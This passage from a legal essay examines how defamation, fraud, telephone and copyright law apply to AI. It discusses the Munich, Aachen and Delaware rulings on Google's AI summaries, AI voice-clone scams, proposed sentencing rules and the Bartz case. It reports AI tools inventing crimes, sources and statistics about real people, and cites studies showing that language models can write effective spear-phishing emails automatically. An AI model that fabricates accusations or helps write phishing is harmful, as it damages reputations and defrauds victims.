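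The two courts differ less on disclaimers than they first appear to. Riehl had received repeated warnings, while LG München I found that the overviews contained no hint that they might be unreliable. It rejected the links and the public's general caution as defences, so it did not have to decide what effect a blunt warning inside the text would have had. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* emphasises the larger difference: the German court considered the casual reader. That seems the fairer test for a service that answers the general public, because newspapers have to meet it too.

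Google relied on *Walters* when it asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss a suit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. The court replied that Cason had ruled on evidence about what Riehl saw, whereas it had no evidence of which warnings had appeared to which users. It left the question of the disclaimers for later. It also noted that Delaware does not require proof that anyone believed the statement, only that a third party would understand it as defamatory.

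The Munich court treated an opinion written by AI differently from one written by a person. It classed the claim about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even if it is unfounded. But it gave this opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced it, so it expressed nobody's conviction and served mainly commercial ends. This probably did not change the result, since the opinion rested on a supposed link to other companies, which the publishers had credibly denied in a sworn statement. In a closer case, however, a harsh sentence that a journalist could lawfully publish could be unlawful if it came from Google. A defender of the court could say that the right comparison is with someone who writes reviews for money and has no view of the companies reviewed.

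### Author or search engine

Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that a search engine operator has to act only after specific notice of an obvious violation, because nobody could check the whole web in advance and people could hardly use the internet without search. Google asked for the same treatment for AI Overviews.

LG München I refused to treat Google as only an intermediary, for several reasons. The overviews used their own words and structure, and gave advice such as not to pay the bills. They also contained claims that none of the linked pages made. The first source cited, an article on a law firm's website, did not mention the publishers. Google could compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, and people could find their way around the internet without AI summaries. If Google were only an intermediary, the publishers might also have nobody to sue, because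 the websites had never made the false statement and Google would have to remove it only if it was obviously unlawful.

That last reason applies the no-exemption rule, since anyone who had written the same summary by hand would have been liable for it. A comparison with a librarian helps explain the other reasons. A librarian who hands over five books about a company is not responsible for what is in them, but one who writes a summary accusing the company of fraud, when none of the books does, has made a new accusation.

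Four days later another German court treated AI summaries more like the pile of books. In the case before LG Berlin II (2026), an owner of perfume brands objected that Google's AI answers mentioned its trademarks while directing users to sellers of "scent twins", cheaper perfumes that smell similar. The court rejected the claim. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court reasoned that users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites, and that Google merely provides the technical framework.

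The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because liability for every generated answer could make companies remove too much. But SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) shows that both results could be right. The Berlin summaries stayed largely within the search results, and each statement linked to a result that supported it. The legal question was also different. Under trademark law, it was whether Google used the names to promote its own goods, and Google does not sell perfume.

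Neither ruling settles whether a company is liable when its AI summary accurately repeats a defamatory article. A newspaper is generally liable for repeating another paper's false accusation, so if Google were judged like a newspaper, it would be liable even though its software had invented nothing. The Munich court's point about Google's own words supports that result, but its point about invented claims does not apply.

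On September 24, 2026, a court in Aachen extended the Munich reasoning to AI Mode, a part of Google's search that gives longer generated answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor and former professor. Searches for his name produced text that attributed to him another professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes. Google declined to act on his complaint, and a lawyer's letter did not help. The court then prohibited the statements in urgent proceedings.

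In an earlier ruling, in September 2025, a Frankfurt court found for Google. Plastic surgeons had objected to an AI Overview about a medical procedure, but according to PPC Land the court found that the text was not false when read in full. It accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview. The claim rested on competition law, as heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains, so the ruling gives at most indirect support for liability in defamation.

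The Munich and Aachen orders are preliminary. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich order, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

In the United States, Section 230 protects websites from suits over users' posts, and whether it protects an AI company also depends on whether the AI is treated as an author or as a search engine. The statute covers only information "provided by another information content provider". Volokh argues that it probably does not cover text that a model composes, because the statute counts anyone responsible even in part for creating information as a content provider. An AI company could answer that everything its model writes comes from other people's writing and the user's question. That defence may be good when the model repeats somebody's post word for word, or when a user asks it to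 write that a neighbour is a thief, but it is poor in a case like Walters's, because neither Riehl nor the lawsuit supplied the accusation of embezzlement.

Google did not raise Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit, so the Delaware court did not consider it. If a court applied it to accusations invented by AI, AI companies would have an advantage even over other online businesses, since a news website is liable for what its own reporters write.

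### Who received the statement

Starbuck's complaint lists twenty-two statements that Google's AI tools produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They include claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of this is true. On July 24, 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion to dismiss that AI output can be defamatory, so the court took no position on that question and applied established defamation law to the other issues.

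Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication because he had not identified who received the statements. He replied by citing output from Google's AI, which said it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not reasonably accuse the AI of habitually producing falsehoods and then rely on its output. This objection is strong as a point about evidence, because a chatbot that makes up criminal convictions can also make up statistics. The court let the allegation stand only because a complaint in Delaware has to show that success is possible, not probable. Starbuck also alleged that two people had asked him in person about things they had learned from Google's AI, though his lawyer acknowledged that identifying them might be difficult.

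This difficulty is less common with newspapers, because courts can presume that somebody read an article in a newspaper people buy, and every copy contains the same words. Google's AI tools, as LG Berlin II noted, generate a new text for each query and do not reliably repeat it. A councillor who asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he is a thief has shown only that he received the statement, which is not publication to a third party. He would face a similar difficulty if a person had spread the gossip in many separate telephone calls, so the equal-treatment principle gives him no special help. But the company may have records of the chatbot's conversations, which he could request once his suit survives a motion to dismiss.

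### Fault before and after a complaint

Cason's second reason for ruling against Walters was that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it sometimes invented things. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer ChatGPT gave Riehl would probably be false. On negligence, Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, emphasises that the company led the industry in reducing such errors and took great care to warn users about the rest.

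The comparison with a newspaper partly supports OpenAI. Every editor knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong, and knowing this does not make each mistake malicious or even negligent. But an editor who knows that a reporter regularly invents crimes and prints that reporter's work unchecked is reckless. Whether a chatbot is more like the newspaper or the reporter depends on how often it invents accusations against real people and what its developer could have done to prevent it. Leading the industry does not prove that a company took reasonable care, because the whole industry might be careless.

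Volokh thought that a plaintiff would have a much stronger case after the company received a complaint. Once a company knows that its model is producing a particular false accusation, and does nothing reasonable to stop it, the company can no longer say that it was unaware. Even a public figure might then be able to prove actual malice. Volokh also considered negligent design claims by private plaintiffs. A developer could, for example, have its software check whether a quotation appears in the newspaper it cites.

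Starbuck's case is close to what Volokh described. He complained publicly to Google on X in December 2023, when its chatbot was called Bard. An employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received two letters from him, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the twenty-two statements appeared. Google responded publicly to the suit that most of his complaints concerned Bard's errors, which it said it had dealt with in 2023 (quoted in PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*).

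The Delaware Superior Court had not seen the letters and did not know which falsehoods they mentioned. It was enough that the letters might have identified the same statements and reached people at Google who could have acted but did not. Google said that a complaint should have gone to the engineers responsible for the output, but the court would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for it. The court also considered Starbuck's allegation that the AI had invented its sources, because a fabricated story can be evidence of actual malice.

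The court even accepted, for the time being, the allegation that the AI had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. This is very weak evidence, because nothing shows that the model had access to facts about its designers' motives. One of the Aachen court's reasons has a similar problem. The court wrote that Google would have found that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. But an AI that confuses two professors may also wrongly accept a complaint about a true statement. The Munich court proposed a better test, which is to compare the AI's answer with its sources.

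Notice is also more complicated when the falsehood keeps changing. A newspaper can withdraw a story once it learns the story is false. But the false statements about Starbuck ranged from sexual assault to military service he had never claimed, so a filter that blocked one of them would have missed the others. Google could argue that a letter about the first accusation gave it no knowledge of the second, but that argument becomes less convincing with each new false statement. An editor who had already received complaints of three invented crimes by the same man would be reckless to print a fourth without checking.

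Google was at least able to correct its summaries in the Munich case. The publishers complained on February 2, 2026, and a search eight days later still produced a similar text. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The court granted the injunction anyway because the old claims might return.

German courts can issue such an injunction without finding fault, and Google could have to pay up to €250,000 for each violation. Much of the contrast with *Walters* comes from the remedy. Walters wanted compensation for a past statement, which US law makes depend on fault. The publishers did not ask for damages; they wanted Google to stop. They would not have had to prove fault to get the same injunction against a newspaper either.

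AI companies object that they could not offer such systems if they were liable for every false answer. The objection has some force against a rule that awards damages without fault. A newspaper prints a limited number of stories and can check each one, whereas a chatbot may answer millions of questions a day, so even a low error rate produces many false statements. Walters's argument came close to liability without fault, because every developer knows that its model makes mistakes. But LG München I noted that Google had offered no support for its claim at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible.

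The objection is much weaker against liability after notice, which lets a company offer its product and correct particular errors. But the company may correct too much. Complaints are easy to send but take work to investigate, so the easiest response may be to block every answer about the person who complained, including true criticism. PPC Land reports that German businesses have systematically used complaint procedures under the EU's Digital Services Act to get online reviews removed. The Munich court increased this danger a little by refusing to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. It left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

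If an AI's false statement is about a private person or business, requiring the AI company to take reasonable care in design and investigate specific complaints would come closest to what the law expects of a human publisher. If it is about a public figure in the United States, the company's failure to act on a specific, well-supported complaint should count as evidence of actual malice, as a newspaper's refusal to retract can.

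### Damage

The last of Cason's three reasons, that Walters could not recover any damages, has little to do with AI. If a human assistant had made the same accusation to Riehl alone, and Riehl had found the mistake the same afternoon, Walters would have had just as much trouble showing that it had harmed him.

Starbuck can point to more harm. Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that he had not described any real harm to his reputation. The Delaware Superior Court found that in Tennessee emotional distress can be enough. Starbuck had described his fear that somebody who believed the accusations would attack him or his family, and he had already received death threats. His complaint would survive under the law of either state, so the court did not choose between them. At trial he will still have to show that the AI's statements caused the distress, which may be difficult because his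 politics had already made him enemies.

A business may find it easier to prove a loss. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over false AI-generated statements that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court. That request was still pending when Haynes Boone described the case. If the courts decide that Wolf River is not a public figure, it may have to prove only negligence. A jury could then have to decide how much checking a careful company does before its software produces a statement that a business broke the law.

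## Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is deception for gain. In a US civil suit, the victim generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true, and meant the victim to rely on it. The victim must also have reasonably relied on it and lost something as a result. Prosecutors have less to prove under the federal mail and wire fraud statutes, which punish schemes to get money or property through important falsehoods. They must show that the defendant intended to defraud somebody, but not that the scheme worked.

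Suppose a thief phones a retired man, pretends to be his grandson, and asks for $2,000 to get out of jail. The thief may be a good mimic, mumble on a bad line, or use software that clones the grandson's voice. As with the bookkeeper's forged invoice, the method does not affect whether this is fraud.

This makes fraud the strongest case for the no-exemption rule. The same act without AI is easy to find, because thieves impersonated relatives by telephone long before AI could. Fraud also involves a person who means to deceive, while there is often no such person when a chatbot invents something about a stranger. The use of AI may even help the retired man in a civil suit, since it is more reasonable to trust a voice that sounds exactly like his grandson's.

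US officials under two presidents have taken this view. In April 2023 four federal agencies said jointly that their existing powers cover automated systems as they cover other practices. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, said in March 2024 that fraud using AI is still fraud. Khan's remark that there is no AI exemption came that September, when the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases involving AI. The White House framework would let states keep enforcing general laws, including fraud laws, against AI developers and users.

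Some of those five cases involved false claims about AI rather than deception using it. DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer, and an order that became final in early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000. In a more unusual case, the commission objected that Rytr's writing tool, which could turn a few words into a detailed customer review, could fill the market with false reviews. The commission, by then under new leadership, set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. That reversal helps toolmakers, but a shop that posts invented reviews is as liable as before.

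### Heavier penalties for using AI

Neither of the two rules covers how severely to punish an unlawful act, so a legislator could double the sentence for AI fraud without breaking either. But the fairness argument for equal treatment counts against doing so. If two thieves take $2,000 from two pensioners with the same lie, and one used a chatbot to correct the spelling, it is hard to see why that thief should spend longer in prison.

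In November 2025, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), which would increase penalties for fraud committed with AI. Its findings mention callers who used AI to imitate the voices of White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Biometric Update's *Congress moves to confront the rise of deepfake fraud* quotes Dunn as saying that when criminals use AI to defraud people, "the consequences should be severe to match the crime".

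The bill would raise maximum fines but no maximum prison terms. Mail and wire fraud ordinarily carry up to twenty years, and that would not change if the offender used AI. The maximum fine for using AI in either offence would be $1 million, whereas the usual limit for individuals is $250,000 or twice the gain or loss. For bank fraud with AI, the maximum fine would double to $2 million, but the maximum prison term would remain thirty years. Impersonating a federal official with AI would still carry up to three years. The drafting may help some defendants. Wire fraud that affects a bank already carries up to thirty years, and a defendant who had used AI could argue that the new AI provision reduced this to twenty.

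A larger problem is that the bill applies to any fraud committed "with the assistance of" AI. It uses a broad definition of AI from a 2020 statute, so a thief who used AI to correct his spelling could face the higher fine. Like the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the bill would cover more conduct as the technology became common, until the higher fine became the standard fine for fraud.

A second bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), would instead create a new offence, with a maximum sentence of three years. It would prohibit using a realistic digital imitation to pose as a real or imaginary person with the intent to defraud. Despite its title, the bill also covers imitations made without AI, by "any other computer-generated or technological means". The offence would therefore include a skilled sound editor splicing together old recordings of the grandson,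 but not a mimic telephoning live.

The Office of Congressman Vern Buchanan, in *The AI Fraud Accountability Act Makes Clear*, announced that under the bill people who use AI to defraud Americans "will be prosecuted". Prosecutors can already charge them with wire fraud, which carries a much longer maximum sentence than the bill's offence. The more useful parts of the bill would let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the prohibition in civil cases, apply the offence to conduct abroad, and set up a working group on detecting and tracing digital imitations.

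Neither bill has become law. Congress.wiki's *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* showed no progress on the first bill by June 2026, and LegiList's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026) showed no action on the second after its referral to a Senate committee in March.

### The sentencing guidelines

Congress sets maximum sentences, but federal judges start from advisory guidelines when they choose a sentence. The guidelines assign a crime an offence level based on its features, and a higher level means a longer recommended sentence. They could therefore recommend longer sentences for crimes committed with AI without any new statute.

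In early 2024, Monaco warned that prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where the misuse of AI made an offence significantly more dangerous. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) wrote to the Sentencing Commission, which is responsible for the sentencing guidelines, and urged it to consider how AI affects the ways people commit crimes. According to White & Case's *DOJ Recommends AI-Specific Sentencing Enhancement*, the department's Criminal Division wanted the commission to consider adding an AI-specific increase to the chapter of the guidelines that applies across different kinds of crime.

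The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) responded with a more general proposal that did not name AI. The guidelines already add two levels to a fraud that involves "sophisticated means", and raise the total to at least level 12. The term now covers conduct that is especially complex or intricate, such as hiding money through shell companies. Under the definition proposed in December 2025, an offender could reach that complexity "by using advanced or emerging technologies" in ways that ordinary users do not. Correcting a letter with a chatbot probably would not have counted, since ordinary users do that, but running thousands of calls in cloned voices probably would have.

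The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), which represents the defence bar, seldom want the same things from criminal law, but both objected. In *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the foundation argued that "the same crime should get the same time". It accepted longer sentences for means that increase a fraud's scale or make it harder to detect, because such a fraud is worse. But it said the commission should name AI if it had AI in mind, and explain why AI makes a difference. Otherwise, the foundation argued, a future judge might lengthen a sentence because the fraudster drove a newly fuel-efficient car.

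NACDL's *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026) made the more basic objection that an unusual use of technology may reflect an offender's creativity rather than culpability, which depends on intent. NACDL also doubted that judges could say which technologies are emerging, noting that the average federal judge is nearly 68. It is right that cleverness by itself deserves no extra punishment. But it goes too far if it means that only intent should affect a sentence. The guidelines have always counted harm too, and a method that lets a thief reach more people or escape more often increases the expected harm.

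The commission did not adopt the proposal. In April 2026, the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) announced a package that adjusted the economic-crime guidelines for inflation but left out the change to sophisticated means, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*. The commission's plans for the following year, listed in its *Federal Register Notice of Final 2026-2027 Priorities* (2026), do not mention AI.

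The inflation adjustment may unintentionally shorten sentences for some fraud committed with AI. Under the adjustment, which was due to take effect on November 1, 2026, the loss that first raises the offence level goes from $6,500 to $9,000, according to Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026). A thief who takes $8,000 with a cloned voice would therefore avoid an increase that applied a year earlier. This is also equal treatment, since a thief who takes the same amount without AI gets the same reduction.

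### What a sentence already counts

A judge can punish the worst AI frauds more heavily without asking whether AI was involved. Loss is a principal factor under the fraud guideline, and it includes loss that the offender intended but did not cause. Someone who tries to take $2,000 from each of a thousand people may therefore be sentenced for much more than $2,000, even if only one of them pays. A separate table raises the offense level according to the number of victims, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Notice of Proposed Amendments* (2015) shows that it was in use long before chatbots. The existing increase for sophisticated means covers elaborate concealment.

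A separate increase for AI would often count the same harm twice. If AI let the thief reach more people, the loss and the number of victims already reflect that. If it didn't, the use of AI made little difference. In NACDL's example, a first offender who steals less than $6,500 under a statute with a maximum below twenty years has an offence level of 6. The recommended sentence is zero to six months, and the judge can choose probation. If the offender used sophisticated means, the level rises to 12 and the recommended sentence to ten to sixteen months. An automatic increase for AI on the same terms would send people to prison for small thefts because of the software they used.

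The existing factors don't cover all of the harm, however. A man who hears what sounds like his grandson begging for help may suffer more than one who reads a clumsy email, even if both lose $2,000. The commission had also proposed to count psychological harm and emotional trauma in sentences for economic crime. That would have covered the harm from a cloned voice and treated a cruel human mimic the same way. The Washington Legal Foundation opposed the proposal, partly because prosecutors might use sentencing to punish wrongs they had never charged, and the commission left it out of the April package as well. I think it was a better idea than an increase for AI, if judges required real evidence of the harm.

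### When a cheap attempt pays

Supporters of heavier penalties can still argue that a sentence that fits the harm of one fraud may be too light to deter a thief who can now attempt thousands with AI.

Suppose each telephone call a thief makes has a 0.1% chance of success and each success brings in $2,000, so that a call brings in $2 on average. If the thief has to hire somebody to talk, at $5 per call, the thief loses an average of $3 per call and has no reason to begin, even if the police never catch anyone. If software can make the call for one cent, the thief gains $1.99 on average, and only the threat of punishment is left to deter the thief. If each call carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of punishment, the penalty must be worse for the thief than losing $19,900, which is $1.99 multiplied by 10,000.

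| Cost of a call | Chance of success | Chance of punishment per call | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | none |
| 1 cent | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | $19,900 |
| 1 cent | 0.1% | 1 in 5,000 | $9,950 |
| 1 cent | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,990,000 |

So a fall in cost can create a need for punishment. But most people would pay more than $19,900 to avoid a year in prison, so existing sentences for fraud might be enough at those odds. If the odds of punishment are one in a million, which may be closer to the truth for a thief in a country that won't extradite, the necessary penalty is almost $2 million, and no realistic fine for using AI would make up the difference.

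Raising the chance of punishment would do more than raising the penalty. If the police double that chance, they halve the penalty needed to deter the crime. Figures in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines* (2026) add up to just under 5,000 people sentenced under the fraud and theft guideline in fiscal year 2024. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 860,000 complaints in 2024. The gap is very wide, although the two numbers don't give a true rate of punishment, because one thief can cause thousands of complaints and states also prosecute fraud. A penalty for using AI could even make cases harder to bring because, as Congress.wiki notes, investigators would have to prove that AI was involved.

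The White House's recommendation that Congress "augment existing law enforcement efforts" against AI impersonation scams could help with this, depending on what it means. Kraus thinks it might mean better coordination between agencies or wider liability, as in the AI Fraud Accountability Act. Based on the arithmetic above, hiring more investigators would be a better use of money.

Telephone companies and banks can also make fraudulent calls unprofitable without catching anyone. If each call costs one cent and each successful call brings in $2,000, the thief breaks even when one call in 200,000 succeeds. Telephone companies could lower the success rate towards that level by filtering calls, or banks could do so by delaying unusual payments by elderly customers.

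The calculation assumes that thieves know the odds and care only about the average result, which is doubtful. It also assumes that each call carries its own risk of punishment, although a thief already running a large scheme may think one more call adds no risk. That is a reason to make sentences rise with the size of the scheme, but not to make them depend on AI, because an old automatic dialler can also make mass calling easy, and a thief who uses AI for a single careful call isn't running a large scheme.

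### Experiments with phishing

AI could also change the other numbers in the calculation. The best evidence concerns phishing, in which a message tricks somebody into following a link or giving away information. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails to 112 participants. Between 19% and 28% clicked a link in generic phishing emails, 30% to 44% in emails written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% in emails that people wrote following a set of rules about what makes a message convincing.

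A year later, AI matched human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. Generic phishing emails got clicks from 12% of recipients. Personalised emails got clicks from 54%, whether human experts wrote them or AI researched and wrote them without human help. When a person checked and improved the AI's work, the rate was 56%. With only about 25 people in each group, the difference between 54% and 56% could easily be chance, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large for that.

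In a further test that Heiding and Lermen reported in 2025, about 11% of 108 older volunteers fell for emails written by commercial chatbots. No volunteers received human-written emails for comparison, so the test can't show whether AI writes such emails better or worse than a human thief. The three tests also used different messages and people, so the lower figure doesn't mean that older people are harder to fool.

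These results support judging a single fraud the same way whether or not it was done with AI. The automated email in the 2024 experiment was about as persuasive as an expert's, so a person who fell for it suffered no new kind of wrong. However, a thief could now get an expert's success rate without paying an expert. Not every click leads to a theft, but if successful thefts rose in the same proportion as clicks, to four and a half times as many, the average call in the earlier example would be worth $9 instead of $2. The call would then be profitable even if it cost $5, and if it cost one cent, the penalty needed to deter it would rise from $19,900 to $89,900.

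Loss figures are a worse guide than the experiments to how much AI might add to fraud. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre reached $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023. But losses had been climbing for years before chatbots could write a convincing email, and victims often can't tell whether a thief used AI.

### Artificial voices on the telephone

The conduct described so far is unlawful with or without AI, but a US rule about telephone calls also affects honest callers and treats some of them worse if they use AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 prohibits many calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called has agreed beforehand. On February 8, 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling took effect immediately, according to Lerman Senter.

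A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, which is illegal regardless of the voice used. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in June 2025.

The consent rule covers much more than such tricks. Suppose a candidate for the local council wants to ask five hundred voters for their support. She can dial their mobile phones one by one and talk to them without asking first. If an AI version of her voice makes the same calls, she generally needs each voter's consent, even if every call begins by disclosing that AI is speaking. This breaks the no-added-burden rule if the comparison is with the candidate making the calls herself.

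One could also compare the AI voice with a tape recording, which she would have needed consent to use since 1991. By that comparison, the FCC added no burden and only refused AI an exemption. The law's purpose supports this comparison. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a case in which the court explained that Congress was concerned with technology that lets callers place calls "en masse without need for live human operator". An AI voice that calls five hundred voters at once fits this description well, although it can hold a conversation, unlike a tape.

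The purpose fits less well when someone who has lost the ability to speak types sentences for an AI voice to read to a plumber. That person makes one call and takes part in all of it, so the right comparison is with an ordinary caller. The FCC recognised the problem in 2024, when it proposed protections for people with disabilities who use AI on the telephone, according to RCR Wireless. The same proposal would have required AI-generated calls to disclose that they are AI-generated, which is more than the law requires of calls that play a recorded message.

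The FCC's ruling has since lost some of its authority. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the statute and must decide for themselves whether it is correct. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* points out that the resulting uncertainty could hurt callers as well as help them. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Why Does the TCPA Equal Chaos* (2025) predicts challenges to the AI ruling because it is debatable whether a generated copy of a real person's voice is "artificial".

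I think the FCC's reading of "artificial" would probably survive a challenge. A voice generated by software is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, however closely it resembles somebody's. A caller could argue that Congress in 1991 was thinking of machines that talked and could not listen. But Congress wrote "artificial or prerecorded", and "artificial" would add little if it covered only recordings.

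Courts have already rejected another of the FCC's requirements, that consent to telemarketing calls of this kind be in writing. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit held in February 2026 that spoken consent is enough. JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls* (2026) reports that a federal court in Maryland agreed in March. Calls with AI voices still need consent under both decisions. The Illinois ruling might remove that need in some cases, because it held that the statute does not cover a call that a live operator starts, even if a recording plays later. On the same reasoning, a company could have a person dial and say hello, then have an AI voice make the sales pitch.

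## Copyright: whether training a model is like reading, and who copies when a model does

Copyright restricts copying a work but not learning from it. Developers of AI models compare training to reading, which needs nobody's permission, while authors and publishers compare it to running books through a photocopier. Both sides can say they only want the law to treat AI as it treats people.

Copyright protects an author's expression, such as the wording of a novel or the melody of a song, but not facts, ideas or styles. A writer can borrow two hundred crime novels from a library, work out how their authors hide the murderer, and write her own without owing those authors anything. But if she types out a chapter of somebody else's novel and sells it, she infringes copyright, even if she typed it from memory and believed the words were hers, because infringement requires no fault. In 1976 a US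 judge held that George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", even though the judge accepted that Harrison had copied the older song subconsciously. So the questions about intent that make it difficult to apply fraud law to AI agents matter much less in copyright.

US law excuses some copying as fair use. CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), an article from a technology trade association, lists the four factors a court considers: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, courts often ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it adds something new and has a further purpose or a different character. A parody of a love song can be transformative because it copies the song to make fun of it.

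In 2023 the US Supreme Court made this harder to show. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith, because she also licensed her photographs to magazines for much the same purpose.

EU law has no general fair use defence, but a 2019 directive contains two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns. The first lets research organisations and cultural institutions copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for scientific research. The second lets anyone else copy lawfully accessible works for mining unless the owner has opted out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Both exceptions apply whether or not the analysis uses AI.

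The EU's AI Act adds a duty specific to AI by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. Under Recital 106, this duty should apply wherever the provider trained the model. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the recital with the US government's view that training is fair use. A company could train a model lawfully in Texas and still have to respect a French newspaper's refusal if it wanted to sell the model in France.

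### The argument from human learning

The argument that compares training a model to reading has two premises. The first is that people may read works and use what they learn to write new ones without permission. The second is that training is the same kind of activity. If both are true, and the law should treat like cases alike, training should not need permission either.

The first premise is true of reading, but not of making copies to read. The crime writer can borrow two hundred novels, but she can't photocopy them all to study at home. The US Copyright Office made this point in its May 2025 report on training, using the example of a student who copies all the books in a library to educate himself.

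US courts have ruled against people who copied works to help someone learn. Copyright Alliance (2026), a brief for a group that represents copyright owners, cites two examples. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles to keep for their research. The court held that this was not fair use, partly because the company could have paid for a licence. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop that sold students packs of excerpts for their courses also lost.

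*Unsettled Law* (2024) uses the demand for equal treatment as an argument against AI companies. It argues that few people would copy more than a few thousand works even if they copied every book they read. If companies may copy millions of books because learning from them is transformative, people should be free to copy books too, since they also turn what they read into new books and theories. Readers don't have that freedom, so giving it only to AI companies would be an exemption for AI.

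The second premise depends on what happens in training. A developer first downloads or scans the text and stores it, and usually makes further copies while removing duplicates and formatting. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct tokens become slightly more probable.

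Only adjusting the parameters resembles learning. The earlier steps leave complete copies on a disk, and anyone with access could print the book from them. The crime writer makes no copy when she reads a library book, and copyright law does not treat her memory of it as one. The second premise therefore fails for the steps that copyright law most clearly covers, and would fail even if models learned exactly as children do.

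Developers have a better argument if they admit the copying and ask courts to excuse it. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls some mass copying "non-expressive", because nobody reads the copies for the authors' expression. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) gives plagiarism detection as an example. A program that compares a student's essay with a million others has to copy them all, but nobody will read the copies instead of buying the originals. Courts accepted a similar argument when Google scanned whole libraries to let people search the text of books.

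However, *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* argues that this reasoning cannot excuse all training of generative models, because such models can show people copyrighted expression. Sag would still apply the reasoning to generative models. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026), he supports separating the training from any infringing text the model later produces. This separation is reasonable, provided courts hold somebody responsible for the infringing text.

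Memory is another difference between models and readers. People forget the wording of most of what they read, whereas a model can sometimes reproduce long passages exactly, especially if they appeared many times in its training data. But having a good memory doesn't infringe copyright. An actor needs permission to perform a new play, but not to know every line of it by heart.

A model's memory could also matter because the model itself might count as a copy. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats training as compressing works into a model's parameters. A compressed music file is a copy of a song although it looks nothing like the sheet music. The comparison fits a lyric that anyone can extract from the model, but it is much weaker for a novel that has only made certain words slightly more probable.

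### Schoolchildren in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*

In June 2025, two federal judges in California disagreed about whether training a model is comparable to human learning. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books to train its Claude models. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies.

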